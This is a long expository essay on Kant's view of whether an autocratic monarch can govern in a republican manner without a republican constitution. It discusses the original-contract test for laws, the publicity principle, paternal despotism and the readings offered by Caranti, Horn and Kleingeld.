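# Whether a monarch can rule in a republican manner without a republican constitution

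## What Kant said about monarchs, republics and despots

The Prussian philosopher Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) held that only a republican constitution is fully rightful, meaning a standing arrangement in which the people make law through representatives and a separate executive applies it. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), he demanded one for every state. His first reason was that only such a constitution follows from the idea of free and equal people uniting to form a state. His second was that it makes war less likely, since citizens who must fight a war, pay for it and carry the debt afterwards will think hard before they agree to it.

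Kant also told kings who held all power themselves to govern in a republican manner, though he did not ask them to abdicate. They should make only laws that the people could have given itself, whether or not they consult the people. This concession is in tension with his demand for a republican constitution. If a king can govern this way completely, it is hard to see what such a constitution adds, and if he cannot, it is hard to see what Kant was asking of him. Kant's remarks on the question are scattered over three essays, a treatise, a late polemical book and several footnotes, and his terms shift a little from one to the next, so a good deal depends on the exact wording.

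### Prussia under two kings

Kant lived all his life under absolute monarchs. Frederick II, who ruled Prussia from 1740 to 1786, described himself as the highest servant of the state and left writers on religion largely alone. His minister for church affairs, K. A. F. von Zedlitz, was a liberal and very close to Kant, as Taylor notes in *Democratic Transitions and the Progress of Absolutism in Kant's Political Thought* (2006). Under the next king, Frederick William II, the reactionary J. C. Wöllner became minister, and Kant was soon in trouble. Brecher and Weber trace the quarrel to parts of his work on religion that appeared in the *Berlinische Monatsschrift*, which also printed two of his political essays. The complete book, *Religion within the Limits of Reason Alone*, came out in 1793 with the approval of the university of Jena, outside Prussia. This was legal, but according to the Routledge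 Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2004) it outraged the king and his minister. They threatened to punish Kant, and he promised to publish nothing more on religion. When the king died in 1797, Kant considered the promise void. The next year he published *The Conflict of the Faculties* (also translated as *The Contest of Faculties*), and described the affair in its preface.

Taylor counts Cronin and Williams among the scholars who see at least some unprincipled accommodation to Prussian realities in Kant's politics. The dates only partly fit the suspicion that he spoke well of monarchs because he had to. Kant first wrote about a monarch's lawmaking in 1784, under a king he admired, and he put the point most strongly, as a duty that monarchs owe, in the book of 1798, after his promise had lapsed. But the promise had covered only religion, and another absolute king was on the throne, so one cannot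 rule out caution altogether.

### Who rules, and how

The central passage for the concession is in *Toward Perpetual Peace*, at 8:352 (scholars cite Kant by volume and page of the Academy edition, the standard German text). To keep readers from confusing a republic with a democracy, Kant separates two questions about a state. The first is who holds supreme power, which determines the form of sovereignty (*forma imperii*). The only three forms are autocracy, in which one person holds power; aristocracy, in which some people hold it together; and democracy, in which everyone does. The second question is how that power is used, whoever holds it. This determines the form of government (*forma regiminis*), which is either republican or despotic.

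Kant treats who holds power and how they use it as separate questions, so a single ruler may in principle govern in either a republican or a despotic way. His concession to monarchs depends on this distinction. He thinks democracy, however, is bound to be despotic, because those who outvote a dissenter also execute the decision against him.

Kant defines a government as republican when its executive power is separate from its legislative power. Under despotism, the state carries out on its own authority laws that it has itself made, and the ruler treats the public will as his private will. Kant supports the definition with an analogy from logic. In a syllogism, the major premise states something universal and the minor premise brings a particular case under it, and one proposition cannot do both. Suppose a law requires every importer of grain to pay a duty. Someone must then determine that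 a particular merchant has imported grain and collect the duty. If whoever made the law also decides whom it covers, nothing makes him follow it. Herb and Ludwig, in *Kants kritisches Staatsrecht* (1994), follow the analogy into the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), where Kant adds the judge, whose verdict is the conclusion. They stress that Kant derives the separation from the concept of right itself, rather than treating it as a device for keeping power in check.

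Kant attributes the law to the general will, the united will of the whole people considered as lawgiver. This will is neither the sum of what individuals happen to want nor the wish of a majority. In *Theory and Practice* (1793) he argues that nobody can wrong himself, but anyone who decides for somebody else may wrong him. Only a law by which all decide for all, and so each for himself, is therefore certain to wrong no one. He concludes that "an individual will cannot legislate for a commonwealth."

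Kant calls the basic law that issues from the general will the original contract. He says that no people ever concluded such a contract and that we need not pretend one did. It is an idea of reason, and it has practical force because it obliges every legislator to frame laws that the united will of a whole people could have produced. How to tell whether a people could agree to a law is a separate and difficult question. The obligation bears on the concession because Kant makes no exception for kings, yet he denies in the same essay that one person's will can legislate, so the tension was present by 1793.

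Two years later Kant added that a form of government that accords with right must include a representative system, and that without one it is despotic and violent whatever the constitution may be. He does not define "representative system" closely, and his readers disagree about what it means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Social and Political Philosophy* presents the view that a single unelected lawgiver can represent the people by adopting its point of view, though Kant thought elected representatives better. Taylor holds that a Kantian republic needs an elected legislature.

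In *On Kant's Distinction between Forms of Sovereignty and Forms of Government*, Demiray reads Kant as mainly claiming that how rulers exercise authority matters more than who they are. Kant does write that the form of government is of incomparably greater concern to the people than the form of state, but he immediately adds that a great deal also depends on whether the form of state is fit to lead to a republican constitution. In a footnote at 8:353, he denies that examples of good rulers support Alexander Pope's claim that only fools quarrel over forms of government and the best administered is best. Kant asks who ruled better than the Roman emperors Titus and Marcus Aurelius, but points out that Titus left the empire to Domitian and Marcus Aurelius left it to Commodus, who were both notoriously cruel. He says a good constitution would have kept these heirs out, since people knew early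 on that they were unfit. In the same note he equates the best manner of governing with the best constitution, which makes it harder to suppose that a king could govern in a republican manner through good character alone.

### Autocrats and monarchs

In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (6:338–339), Kant used his terms more strictly, calling a person who holds all the power in a state an autocrat rather than a monarch. The autocrat is himself the sovereign and makes the law, while a monarch only represents the sovereign. By this usage, a king who executes the laws of a parliament is a monarch, whereas Frederick II was an autocrat. Herb and Ludwig quote an unpublished note in which Kant arranges the terms as steps. Whoever alone stands above the law is a monarch. If he alone also makes the laws, he is the sovereign, or autocrat. If he also applies the law to particular cases, by administering or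 judging, he is a despot. Although the note is not settled doctrine, it shows plainly that Kant saw room for an autocrat who is not a despot, one who makes the laws alone but leaves administering and judging to others.

Kant did not consistently distinguish monarchs from autocrats. In 1795 he used "autocracy" for the authority of a monarch, and in 1798 he again addressed "monarchs" and added that they rule autocratically. So the rulers to whom he made the concession are autocrats in the 1797 sense, people who make the law themselves.

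Kant's opinion of one-man rule also seems to have changed. In 1795 he wrote that a state comes closer to republicanism the fewer rulers it has and the more fully they represent the people, so a monarchy can reach a republican constitution by gradual reform more easily than an aristocracy can. In 1797 he still called autocracy the simplest form of government and the best for administering the law, but he now called it the most dangerous for the people because it invites despotism so strongly. He added that where everyone passively obeys one man, no subject is also a citizen. Herb and Ludwig see this as a change of doctrine. Taylor denies that Kant changed his view, because he was ranking executives in 1795 and legislators in 1797. If Taylor is right, Kant concedes less to monarchy in *Toward Perpetual Peace* than he appears to, since he is discussing a king who only executes the law, and the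 question is whether a king who makes the law can rule in a republican manner.

### What makes a ruler a despot

The Kant Lexicon's entry *Despotism* distinguishes three meanings of the word in Kant's work. In one, found in the *Anthropology* (1798) and related lectures, despotism is law and force without freedom. Kant contrasts it with anarchy, which has law and freedom but no force, barbarism, which has only force, and savagery, which has only freedom. A republic combines all three elements. In another, found in *Toward Perpetual Peace* and the *Metaphysics of Morals*, despotism is the union of lawmaking and execution in one person.

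The remaining sense is paternal government, which Kant attacks in *Theory and Practice* as "the greatest conceivable despotism". A paternal ruler treats his subjects as children who cannot tell what is good for them. They have to rely on his judgement about how they should be happy, and on his kindness to want them happy at all. Kant grants that such a ruler may be benevolent but still calls his government despotic. He contrasts it with patriotic government, in which everyone, including the head of state, thinks himself authorised to protect the rights of the commonwealth by laws of the general will, but never to use the commonwealth as he pleases.

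According to the Lexicon entry, none of the three senses of despotism strictly implies the others, though it conjectures that law and force without freedom is the root and that the other two are varieties of it. So an autocrat can avoid one kind of despotism and still practice another. He might leave all execution of the laws to ministers and courts, but make laws to impose his own idea of happiness on his people. Or he might let them pursue happiness as they please, but decide their lawsuits himself. To govern in a republican manner, he has to avoid both faults.

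### The concession from 1784 to 1798

The earliest version is in *An Answer to the Question: What Is Enlightenment?*, which Kant dated 30 September 1784. Enlightenment, for Kant, is learning to use one's own understanding without another's guidance, and he argues that a body of clergymen may not bind itself by oath to an unalterable creed, and through its members bind the people. His test for a proposed law is "whether a people could well impose such a law upon itself". A people might adopt a creed for a short period, until something better is found, but not one that rules out all later correction. A monarch has even less right to impose on a people what it may not impose on itself, since his legislative authority depends on his uniting the people's collective will in his own.

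Kant assumes here that the monarch is the legitimate legislator. The test limits only what the monarch may enact, and Kant states it without using the word "republican". If anything, the essay gives one-man rule an advantage. Kant writes that only an enlightened ruler with a large and disciplined army can tell his subjects to argue as much as they like so long as they obey, and that no republic would dare to say this. He does expect free thinking to eventually influence even the principles of government.

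In *Theory and Practice* (1793), Kant turned the limit on monarchs into an obligation on every lawgiver. Nobody can enforce it. Kant argues that the head of state alone is beyond coercion, because anyone who could coerce him would be the real head, and so on without end. Herb and Ludwig conclude that the original contract binds the ruler only before his own conscience. His subjects must obey him, but they may say in print that he has done wrong. Kant thought this freedom of the pen was the only safeguard of their rights.

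In *Toward Perpetual Peace*, Kant says that autocracy and aristocracy are always imperfect in so far as they leave room for despotic government, but he concedes that it is at least possible for them to govern "in accordance with the spirit of a representative system". His example is Frederick II, who "at least said" that he was merely the highest servant of the state. By writing "at least", Kant credits the king with describing his office correctly but leaves open whether he lived up to that description. Kant adds in a footnote that grand titles such as "the divinely anointed" ought to humble a ruler, because they remind him that he has taken on a task too great for any human being, the care of other people's rights.

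Kant's fullest statement on this is in *The Conflict of the Faculties*, spread over several pages. He first says, around 7:86, that the only constitution right in itself is republican, at least in its conception. He adds in a note that a people living under a monarchy may not for that reason claim a right to change it, since monarchy may seem the only way to preserve a large state among powerful neighbours. In a further note, he asks why no ruler has ever dared to declare openly that his people have no rights against him. He answers that the declaration would rouse all of them, even if they had lived like docile sheep, well fed and well protected under a kind master. Good treatment by a monarch is therefore not enough for Kant, because beings endowed with freedom cannot be content with comforts that others provide: "It all depends on the principle which governs the provision of such comforts."

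Kant allows at 7:88, in the German text that Herb and Ludwig quote, that a constitution may be republican in its form of state or "only" in its manner of governing (*Regierungsart*). In the second case, a monarch is the single head, and the laws are analogous to those a people would give itself on universal principles of right.

Kant states the duty at 7:90–91. He begins from the idea that those who obey the law should also, united, make it. He says this idea underlies every form of state and is the eternal norm for all civil constitutions. It is a duty to enter a society organised according to this idea, but such a society can be achieved only with great effort, after many conflicts and wars. Because it will not come about soon, monarchs provisionally (*vorläufig*) have a duty to govern in a republican and "not democratic" way, although they rule autocratically. They must treat the people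 according to principles that fit the spirit of laws of freedom, such as a people of mature reason would prescribe to itself, even if the people are not literally asked for their consent.

In this sentence, *vorläufig* ties the duty to a period of waiting, and Kant also gives the reason for the wait. He says the monarch continues to rule (*herrschen*) but must govern (*regieren*) differently. These verbs match the German names of the two classifications of 1795, *Form der Beherrschung* and *Form der Regierung*. By adding "not democratic" in parentheses, Kant rules out the inference that a king who governs in a republican manner must put his laws to a vote. The contrast of spirit and letter echoes the *Metaphysics of Morals*, where Kant had called the three forms of sovereignty only the letter of the original legislation. In 1793 he asked what a people *could* agree to, even if it would in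 fact refuse, but here he asks what a people of mature reason *would* prescribe, which sounds more demanding.

Scholars have drawn three incompatible conclusions from these passages. Some think the concession sets a standard that an autocrat can fully meet, so a king who legislates as the people's representative and leaves others to execute the laws already governs as right requires. Others think it describes a duty that binds the monarch only during the transition to a constitution that will end his sole rule. Still others think it is inconsistent with Kant's claim, at 6:313 of the *Metaphysics of Morals*, that legislative authority can belong only to the united will of the people.

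## The test a republican ruler must apply to laws

All three readings depend on what Kant meant by a law that a people could give itself. He explains this most fully in *Theory and Practice*, where he calls the original contract the touchstone of a law's conformity with right (8:297). He thinks a ruler can apply this test without consulting anybody.

### How the test works

The ruler first states the proposed law, including whom it binds and whom it exempts. He then asks whether a whole people could agree to it. Kant explains at 8:299 that agreement is possible so long as it involves no contradiction, "however bitter they might find it". If the people could not possibly agree, the law is unjust and the ruler must reject it. If they could agree, Kant says it is a duty to consider the law just, even if they would probably refuse it now.

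A law that passes this test may still be foolish. Kant grants that a legislator can misjudge whether a law is prudent, because that depends on experience. But he denies that a legislator can misjudge whether it accords with right, since the idea of the original contract provides an "infallible standard". This is a bold claim, because Kant never says in general terms what makes agreement contradictory. Readers must infer this from his examples and from what he says about the people whose agreement is in question.

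Part of the test appears in Kant's lectures on natural law from the summer of 1784, which survive in a student's transcript. According to Kleingeld, in *Moral Autonomy as Political Analogy* (2018), the criterion there is whether a law is genuinely universal. Kant's example is a ruler who taxes merchants but exempts his favourites. He does not develop it, but Kleingeld takes the fault to be a private exception that rests only on the ruler's preferences. In the margin of the textbook he taught from, Kant wrote that laws possible only through a private choice, "one against all", are violent and therefore despotic.

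The rest comes from three principles that Kant sets out in 1793 as the basis of any rightful state: the freedom of each member as a human being, his equality with the others as a subject, and his independence as a citizen. Kant also argues that nobody can contract away all his rights, because he would also give up the right to make contracts, and the contract would cancel itself. So the contradiction can lie either in the wording of a law or between the law and the rights that its supposed authors cannot surrender.

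### Three kinds of consent

Social contract theorists have long disputed whether just institutions need the actual consent of the people involved or only their hypothetical consent (O'Neill 2015). Kant's standard of possible consent is weaker than both. Kleingeld stresses that in 1784 Kant required only that the people could consent, not that they do or would if asked, and that he concluded that even a despot's laws can be just.

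Kant judges a law by whether the people could agree to it, so their approval, real or predicted, is neither necessary for a just law nor enough to make one. Suppose a king pays for a war with a tax on all his subjects in proportion to their means. An assembly of the estates approved the tax when the war began, but three years later everyone is tired of the war, and a vote would go heavily against the tax. The people could still agree to it, and that would be true even if the assembly had never met. Now suppose a devout people, whom no ruler has ever consulted about religion, would happily vote to fix their creed for all time. Kant thinks they could not agree to such a law, even though they would vote for it.

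One line in the lecture transcript appears to contradict this, because it reports Kant as saying that every law that does not originate in consent is unjust. Kleingeld answers that Kant was still explaining the idea of the contract at that point and turned to the despot's just laws immediately afterwards. Some scholars think that Kant came to require actual consent in later works.

In *The Conflict of the Faculties*, Kant changed the question to what a people of mature reason *would* prescribe to itself. Christoph Horn, in *Kant on the General Will Test and the Categorical Imperative Procedure* (2025, in a volume edited by Brecher and Hirsch), reads this as still a search for contradictions, in which the monarch imagines his people as mature and checks whether they could will the law together. On this reading, the wishes of the actual population still play no part in the test. But the ruler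 must imagine more than before, because he has to disregard any immaturity he sees in his subjects, including any that his own rule has encouraged.

### Privileges, war taxes and creeds

Kant's example of a law that fails the test is one that gives a class of subjects the hereditary privilege of ruling rank. He argues that birth is not a deed of the person born, so nobody can earn a higher legal standing or incur a lower one by it. A hereditary noble could coerce others without their being able to coerce him in return, so he would no longer be their fellow subject. The others could not will this without giving up the equality on which their membership of the state rests.

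The argument applies to rank but hardly to wealth. Kant allows a man to bequeath his property and accepts that this may produce considerable inequality over several generations. But the heirs may not stop others from rising to the same position by talent, industry and luck. Kant also objects to a law under which great feudal estates could never be sold or divided, because it would reserve for one group what everyone should have a chance to acquire.

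In a note to the same passage, Kant discusses a war tax. If the tax falls proportionately on all subjects, they cannot call it unjust merely because they find it oppressive and believe the war is unnecessary. Kant says they are not entitled to judge whether the war is necessary. It may always be unavoidable and the tax indispensable, so they must treat the tax as rightful. But if the state imposed levies on some landowners and spared others of the same rank, a whole people could not agree to the law, and Kant says they may at least make representations against it.

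The test of possible consent can settle whether a war tax treats like cases alike, because anyone can see that from the tax's terms. But whether the war is necessary is a question of fact and strategy, and the ruler has the final say on it. A king could fight a pointless war for ten years, and an even-handed tax to pay for it would pass the test every time. The test therefore does not give an autocrat's subjects the say over war that Kant wanted citizens of a republic to have.

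A law that fixed one creed for everybody would treat all subjects alike, but it fails the test for a different reason. In *An Answer to the Question*, Kant objects that one age cannot bind the next in a way that stops it from correcting its errors and extending its knowledge. He calls such an agreement null and void, even if the supreme power, imperial diets and solemn peace treaties have all ratified it. It would be a crime against human nature, whose "original destiny" lies in that progress. He also rejects a religious constitution that nobody may publicly question, even for a single lifetime.

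He permits a short-term creed only if every citizen, and above all the clergy, is free to publish criticisms of it while it lasts. Once public insight has advanced far enough, people may bring the crown a proposal for change with general, if not unanimous, consent. The change would protect congregations that want a new arrangement without obstructing those that prefer the old one.

Kant used the example again in 1793, adding that a law to perpetuate a creed cannot count as the monarch's real will, so subjects may protest against it. Of his examples, this one is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that the test is only a check for contradictions. A people can vote to fix its creed permanently without any obvious inconsistency. The vote is inconsistent only if one accepts that human beings have a vocation to make progress, or that a generation has no authority over people who do not yet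 exist. Kant accepts the first and comes close to saying the second, but a ruler who accepted neither could apply the test in good faith and pass the law.

### Why benevolence is not enough

Kant rejects paternal government because people disagree about happiness, and each person's idea of it keeps changing, so their wills cannot meet in any common principle. A law that aims at happiness as its end therefore cannot have a general will behind it. From this Kant derives his formula for freedom (8:290), which says that nobody may force me to be happy in his way, and that I may seek happiness as I see fit, provided I leave others the same freedom under a general law. A kind ruler who imposes his own idea of the good life puts his private will in place of the public one, even if his subjects end up happier. Kant expects such a ruler to become a despot, and the people, who will not give up their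 claim to their own happiness, to become rebels.

Kant allows a ruler to promote wealth and a larger population as means of securing the rightful state, especially against foreign enemies (8:298). He gives import restrictions as an example, reasoning that a state without a prosperous people would be too weak to defend itself. The head of state alone decides whether such measures are necessary.

Suppose a king bans imported coffee. The ban can pass the test if he wants to keep money in the country for its defence. But if he believes that his subjects would lead better lives drinking beer, it is paternal government on a small scale. The two bans could be worded identically and differ only in the king's reason, which other people have to infer. A ruler with paternal ambitions could therefore present many of them as matters of national strength. To apply the test honestly, he has to examine his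 own purposes as well as the text of the law.

### Publicity and the burden of representation

Kant offered a test for purposes two years later, in an appendix to *Toward Perpetual Peace*. It holds that all actions affecting the rights of others are wrong if their maxim, the principle on which the agent acts, is incompatible with publicity (8:381). Kant reasons that if my plan can succeed only if I hide my principle, because announcing it would provoke everyone's resistance, then that resistance can only come from the injustice with which the principle threatens everyone. Like the original contract, the test is a thought experiment, so nobody has to announce anything.

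Kant applies the publicity test first to rebellion. A people that founded a state while openly reserving a right to use force against its head would be claiming power over him, and then he would not be the head. The ruler, however, loses nothing by publicly threatening the leaders of a rebellion with death. Kant also applies the test to relations between states. A government that intends to break its promises when its safety requires fails the test, because nobody would form an alliance with a state that admitted this.

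A maxim that cannot survive publicity is unjust, but surviving it does not prove a maxim just, because, as Kant observes, anyone with decidedly superior power has no need to conceal his plans. Publicity therefore least constrains the rulers with the most power to do wrong. The king who bans coffee for his subjects' own good could openly announce his reason. Kant also sketched a positive principle, that maxims which *need* publicity to achieve their end agree with both right and politics, since they can succeed only if the public trusts them. He put off developing it to another occasion.

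Horn treats the publicity principle as a version of the test of possible consent that focuses on the public rather than the legislator, and he finds it unclear how a ruler should use it. Kant may mean that the ruler should announce his intentions and wait for objections, or only that he should imagine doing so. Horn points out that an actual announcement proves little in a reign of terror, because nobody would dare to object. He concludes that the principle should bring about a state under law, with a cautious legislator and a critical public, but already presupposes such a state.

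In *Why does Kant Think that Democracy is Necessarily Despotic?*, Caranti (2023) sets out a more demanding standard, which he calls the burden of representation. Whoever rules, whether one person, some or all, must rule from the standpoint of the general will and not for a private or partisan interest. He regards publicity as necessary for a just decision but insufficient, because it excludes only what one can exclude without consulting experience. The burden of representation also requires a ruler to base decisions on the best available knowledge. One of Caranti's examples is a tax cut for the richest one per cent, proposed in good faith to help the poorest but based on a demonstrably false economic claim. Another is Brazilian president Jair Bolsonaro's delay in responding to the COVID-19 pandemic, which rested on false beliefs about the virus and its treatment. Both policies were fully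 public, and Caranti thinks neither could come from the general will unless one imagines a general will ignorant of basic science.

This is persuasive as an account of governing well on behalf of others, but it is harder to find in Kant's test for laws. In 1793 Kant treated mistakes about a measure's effects as matters of prudence and said that a legislator who makes them does not thereby offend against right. By that standard, the tax cut in Caranti's example would be a blunder but not an injustice. Caranti's requirement fits better as a duty of the person who governs, in addition to the condition that each of his laws must meet. Caranti admits that it is much easier to determine what the general will rules out than what it supports, and that reasonable people will disagree about the common good on the vast majority of political issues. His burden of representation would therefore oblige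 a king to inform himself and argue in terms of the common good, but it would seldom determine which policy he should choose.

### Whether the test excludes enough

Horn objects that if almost any law can pass the test, a monarch who governs in a republican manner has promised very little. He finds four clear conditions in Kant's formulations: a law must leave individuals room for free choice, coordinate their choices by a general rule, be enforceable, and have the usual form of law. He points out that a rule giving men substantial privileges over women would meet all four, as would a rule that only the economically independent count as active citizens. Kant himself defended restrictions of this kind. In *Theory and Practice* he denies the vote to women. He also denies it to servants, shop clerks and day labourers, because they sell their labour rather than a product. On this theory a wigmaker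 may vote but a barber may not, though Kant admits that the line is somewhat difficult to draw.

Horn also objects that the test ignores the goods people need to use their freedom, such as health, education and bodily integrity. He argues that the test cannot explain why censorship is worse than a limit on Sunday shopping without some ranking of freedoms.

The test has more content than the four conditions suggest. Horn holds that a lawgiver's authority rests on the innate right to freedom, which obliges the monarch to respect the freedom, equality and self-determination of all citizens. If the test includes these principles, privileges for men are hard to justify. Kant's argument against the nobility applies directly to them, since being born male is no more a deed than being born a count. Here Kant seems to have misapplied his own standard. The principles do less to challenge his limits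 on the vote, because he explicitly separates equality under the laws from an equal right to make them, and the argument from birth does not apply to a day labourer, whom he excludes for his occupation. Kant can address censorship because he gives public criticism a special place among the freedoms, but he has no general method for ranking the others.

A further reply is that the test should leave a lot open, because different peoples in different circumstances may reasonably choose different laws, and somebody must have authority to settle the matter. Horn explains this openness by treating the test as a deliberately weakened relative of the categorical imperative, Kant's principle that one should act only on maxims one could will as universal law. On his reading, the test applies to one people at one time, covers only outward conduct, and tolerates imperfect laws that a ruler may improve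 later. Kleingeld, who works from the lectures of 1784, sees a closer connection and argues that a single formal principle governs both morality and legislation. Even on her account, the principle only rules laws out and does not select the best one, so a king could always pass the test and still leave his country poor and badly run.

### The ruler as his own judge

The other main objection concerns who applies the test. Kant says that the limit it sets applies to the legislator's judgement, not the subject's. An autocrat is therefore both the only person the test binds and the only one who can decide with authority whether a law passes it. Horn observes that only the king may carry out the thought experiment or judge whether he has done it properly, and that such an unchecked procedure is unlikely to produce good results.

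Kant defends the arrangement with the same argument that puts the head of state beyond coercion, and adds that neither side can be judge in its own suit. This principle is awkward for him, because he then gives the decision to the head of state, who is one of the parties. The argument shows at most that every state needs a final authority. It does not show that one man should hold that authority, or that the lawmaker should also certify the laws. Kant recognized the difficulty in his *Idea for a Universal History* (1784), where he wrote that the highest authority must be just in itself and yet be a human being, and he thought no problem was harder to solve.

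Kant's remedy in *Theory and Practice* is public criticism. He is arguing against Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, who held that a sovereign cannot wrong his subjects, a view Kant finds appalling. For Kant, subjects have rights that they could not give up even if they wanted to, and they may judge for themselves whether the ruler has violated those rights. A loyal subject has to assume that the ruler does not mean to wrong him, so he must attribute any wrong to error or to ignorance of what a law will do. Supposing that the ruler never errs would credit him with divine inspiration, so citizens must be free, with the ruler's own approval, to publish what they think is unjust.

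Criticism helps the ruler apply this test. Without it, he may not notice that a levy spares certain estates, or that a rule he thinks is general favours one family. The people who lose out will notice and can tell him. If he suppresses their complaints, he won't learn of problems he would want to correct. Kant says this puts the ruler in contradiction with himself, since he commands only as the representative of the general will. Kant adds that people have a natural calling to communicate about matters of general concern, and that they form secret societies when they may not do so openly.

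Citizens may criticize a law, but they must obey it while it is in force. In *An Answer to the Question* a citizen who believes a tax is unjust may argue so in print, but he has to pay it, and the state may punish him if he makes a scene when it is collected. An officer may publish on the errors of the military service, but he may not dispute an order while on duty. If objections could stop a law from taking effect, the objectors would hold the final authority that Kant reserves for the head of state. The test of a law would also become whether people would agree to it, rather than whether they could. Even a thousand pamphlets against a proportionate war tax would show only that it is unpopular. The tax is unjust if the king's friends do not pay it, and one pamphlet is enough to prove that. The king ought to repeal the tax when he reads such proof, but if he refuses, Kant allows the author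 only to keep writing against it.

Scholars differ over how much power free speech gives the people. Sweet, in *Kant on Free Speech*, describes it as the mechanism by which a society moves closer to justice, and argues that criticism must be the result of collective agreement. Tafani, in *The sole palladium of the people's rights*, goes further and finds in Kant a power of the people that is permanently opposed to the state and can monitor, judge and ultimately overturn it. The powers to monitor and judge are plainly in Kant's texts. The power to overturn is hard to reconcile with his absolute ban on resistance, unless it means that opinion may in time persuade a government to change its principles. Kant also requires writers to stay within the limits of "esteem and love for the constitution", and a ruler who resents criticism will interpret those limits strictly. Kant's defence of free speech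 assumes a ruler who errs but wants to be corrected. If the ruler does not want correction, subjects have only as much freedom to write as he allows, and Kant's own promise to stop publishing on religion shows how little that could be.

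## The view that an autocrat can meet the republican standard

If a ruler can apply the test of possible consent without asking anybody, he can presumably also pass it. Some of Kant's readers conclude that a single person can govern in a fully republican manner. They take "republican" to describe how someone uses power, so an autocrat who uses it properly has done all that the concession requires. On their view, his government is as republican as any parliament's while he rules this way, even though his subjects may have no guarantee that his heir will do the same. The best evidence for this view is in two paragraphs of *Toward Perpetual Peace* (8:352–353), where Kant argues that rule by everyone must be despotic but rule by one person need not be.

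### One ruler or everyone

Kant's comparison of government with a syllogism applies no matter how many people rule. He uses it to explain why a government that is not representative has, properly speaking, no form. A crowd that makes a law and then picks the people it applies to commits the same fault as a king who does so. But Kant thinks a king, unlike a democratic crowd, can avoid this fault.

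In a town where all thousand citizens both made the laws and carried them out, a general law would bind and protect everyone on the same terms, including a citizen who voted against it. But if they voted 999 to one to banish a man, they would present this as the decision of all, although he had not agreed to it. Kant says that the "all" who decide in such a case are not actually all, and that the general will then contradicts both itself and freedom.

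Kant restricts this verdict to democracy "in the strict sense of the word" (or "proper" in some translations). Caranti looks for the phrase's meaning in Kant's drafts. In one draft, Kant equates democracy in this sense with ochlocracy, or mob rule. In another, he contrasts mere democracy with "a democratic constitution in a representative system", which he treats as the essence of republicanism. So Kant's immediate target is direct democracy.

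The argument still supports the view that an autocrat can meet the republican standard. Kant recognises only two forms of government, republican and despotic, so any government that is not despotic must be republican. He calls direct democracy despotic even though everyone has a share in making the law, but he says only that autocracy, where one person alone has that share, leaves room for despotism. Giving the people a share in lawmaking therefore seems neither sufficient nor necessary for republican government. This inference is vulnerable to Kant's further claim that every government without a representative system is despotic. An autocracy can have such a system if that requires only that the ruler act on behalf of the whole people, but not if it requires deputies whom the people elect.

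Kant remarks that a state comes closer to republicanism the fewer rulers it has and the more they represent. This favours the looser meaning, in which a representative is someone who acts for others, because the remark sounds paradoxical if representation depends on elections. In the town of a thousand, citizens who vote in person act for themselves and represent nobody else, while a single ruler can represent the other 999.

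English translations differ on Kant's second condition. Ian Johnston's version, *On Perpetual Peace* (2012), has "the greater the number of people they represent", while the translation used so far has the greater "representativeness" of those in power. Johnston's wording makes the condition almost redundant, because having fewer rulers leaves more people to represent. The other wording makes better sense of the sentence, since a king may be the only ruler and still represent nobody but himself. On this reading, having few rulers gives a state the opportunity for republican government, which the rulers may or may not take.

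Kant's praise of single rulers is limited. He says the ancient republics did not know the representative system and therefore had to dissolve into despotism, which is most tolerable under a single individual. Here he is only calling rule by one person the least bad form of despotism. His more favorable remark, that a monarchy may govern in the spirit of a representative system, depends on an example.

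### Frederick II as the servant of the state

The example is Frederick II, who set out his idea of kingship in the 1777 essay *Forms of Government and the Duties of Rulers*. He wrote that the citizens granted one of their number pre-eminence only because of the services he could do them, beginning with maintaining the laws. In his view, the king is the state's principal servant and should govern as if he were answerable to the people.

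Frederick's "as if" resembles Kant's view. Neither thinks that the people can call the king to account, and both ask him to behave as if they could. But Frederick was defending monarchy against republics, while Kant used Frederick's description of his office to illustrate how a monarchy can govern in a republican way.

Frederick is a good example for this reading because nothing in Prussia's institutions forced him to rule for anyone else's benefit. If he governed in a republican manner, he did so because of his attitude to his power. But this kind of service is odd, because Frederick, unlike an ordinary servant, decided for himself what the state required of him, and nobody could dismiss him.

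### Caranti on kings and voters

Caranti develops these paragraphs into a general account of republican rule. Many scholars say that Kant's attack on democracy was aimed only at direct democracy and does not apply to a system with delegates. Caranti agrees that direct democracy was the immediate target but denies that delegates solve the problem.

Caranti's argument begins with Athens. If Kant's complaint were that all citizens hold executive office, it would not apply even there. Caranti estimates that only one in thirty to one in fifty of the citizens with legislative power also had executive tasks. Athens lacked a standing framework of law above the assembly, so the assembly could issue whatever decrees it liked, including ostracism, which sent citizens into exile. It exiled Themistocles this way, though he was often no more than a political opponent of those who voted against him.

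Caranti calls this the institutional basis of Athenian despotism and finds a deeper cause in what people use power for. A citizen in the assembly may vote for whatever benefits him or his group, and nobody can accuse him of impropriety. A king may not openly do the same. He may constantly favour his family, but he has to present each decision as serving the common good, because he has no other way to justify ruling over everyone else. A majority feels less need to justify its decisions, because its members assume that a vote of the whole people must be right.

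Caranti uses this contrast to explain the obscure phrases in Kant's text. On his reading, Kant objects to decisions that the losers could not accept even in principle, not to those that some citizens merely dislike, since every decision displeases somebody. Kant's complaint that everyone in a democracy wants to be ruler means that voters treat their share of power as the head of a household treats his own affairs. Democracy is "necessarily" despotic because it permits this, although a given assembly may behave well. A draft note that Caranti cites supports this reading. In it, Kant distinguishes republican from despotic government by whether it rests on the spirit of the people's general will or on some private will, and he does not mention the separation of powers.

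On this account, elected parliaments have the same defect. A deputy who wins a seat by promising to look after one region or industry is expected to keep the promise. Constitutional rights prevent some of the harm, but a majority can respect every right and still be partisan. Caranti's example is a parliament that builds a new road in a region that already has plenty and leaves an equally populous region without any. He considers a system representative in Kant's sense when its rulers follow only the general will, whether or not anyone elected them.

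This explains why Kant could treat a king as more republican than an assembly, but it depends on a doubtful claim about kings. Kant's remark in *The Conflict of the Faculties* that no ruler has dared to tell his people they have no rights against him suggests that kings owe their subjects some justification. Yet in *Toward Perpetual Peace* Kant had to forbid rulers to acquire states by inheritance, exchange, purchase or gift, and he ridiculed the belief "that nations could even marry one another" (Johnston's translation). European dynasties did all this openly, for the benefit of their own houses. The essay also describes the head of a state that is not republican as its owner, who goes to war as if for amusement and leaves his diplomats to find a respectable reason. The kings of Kant's time were evidently allowed to treat a state as family property in at least some of their dealings.

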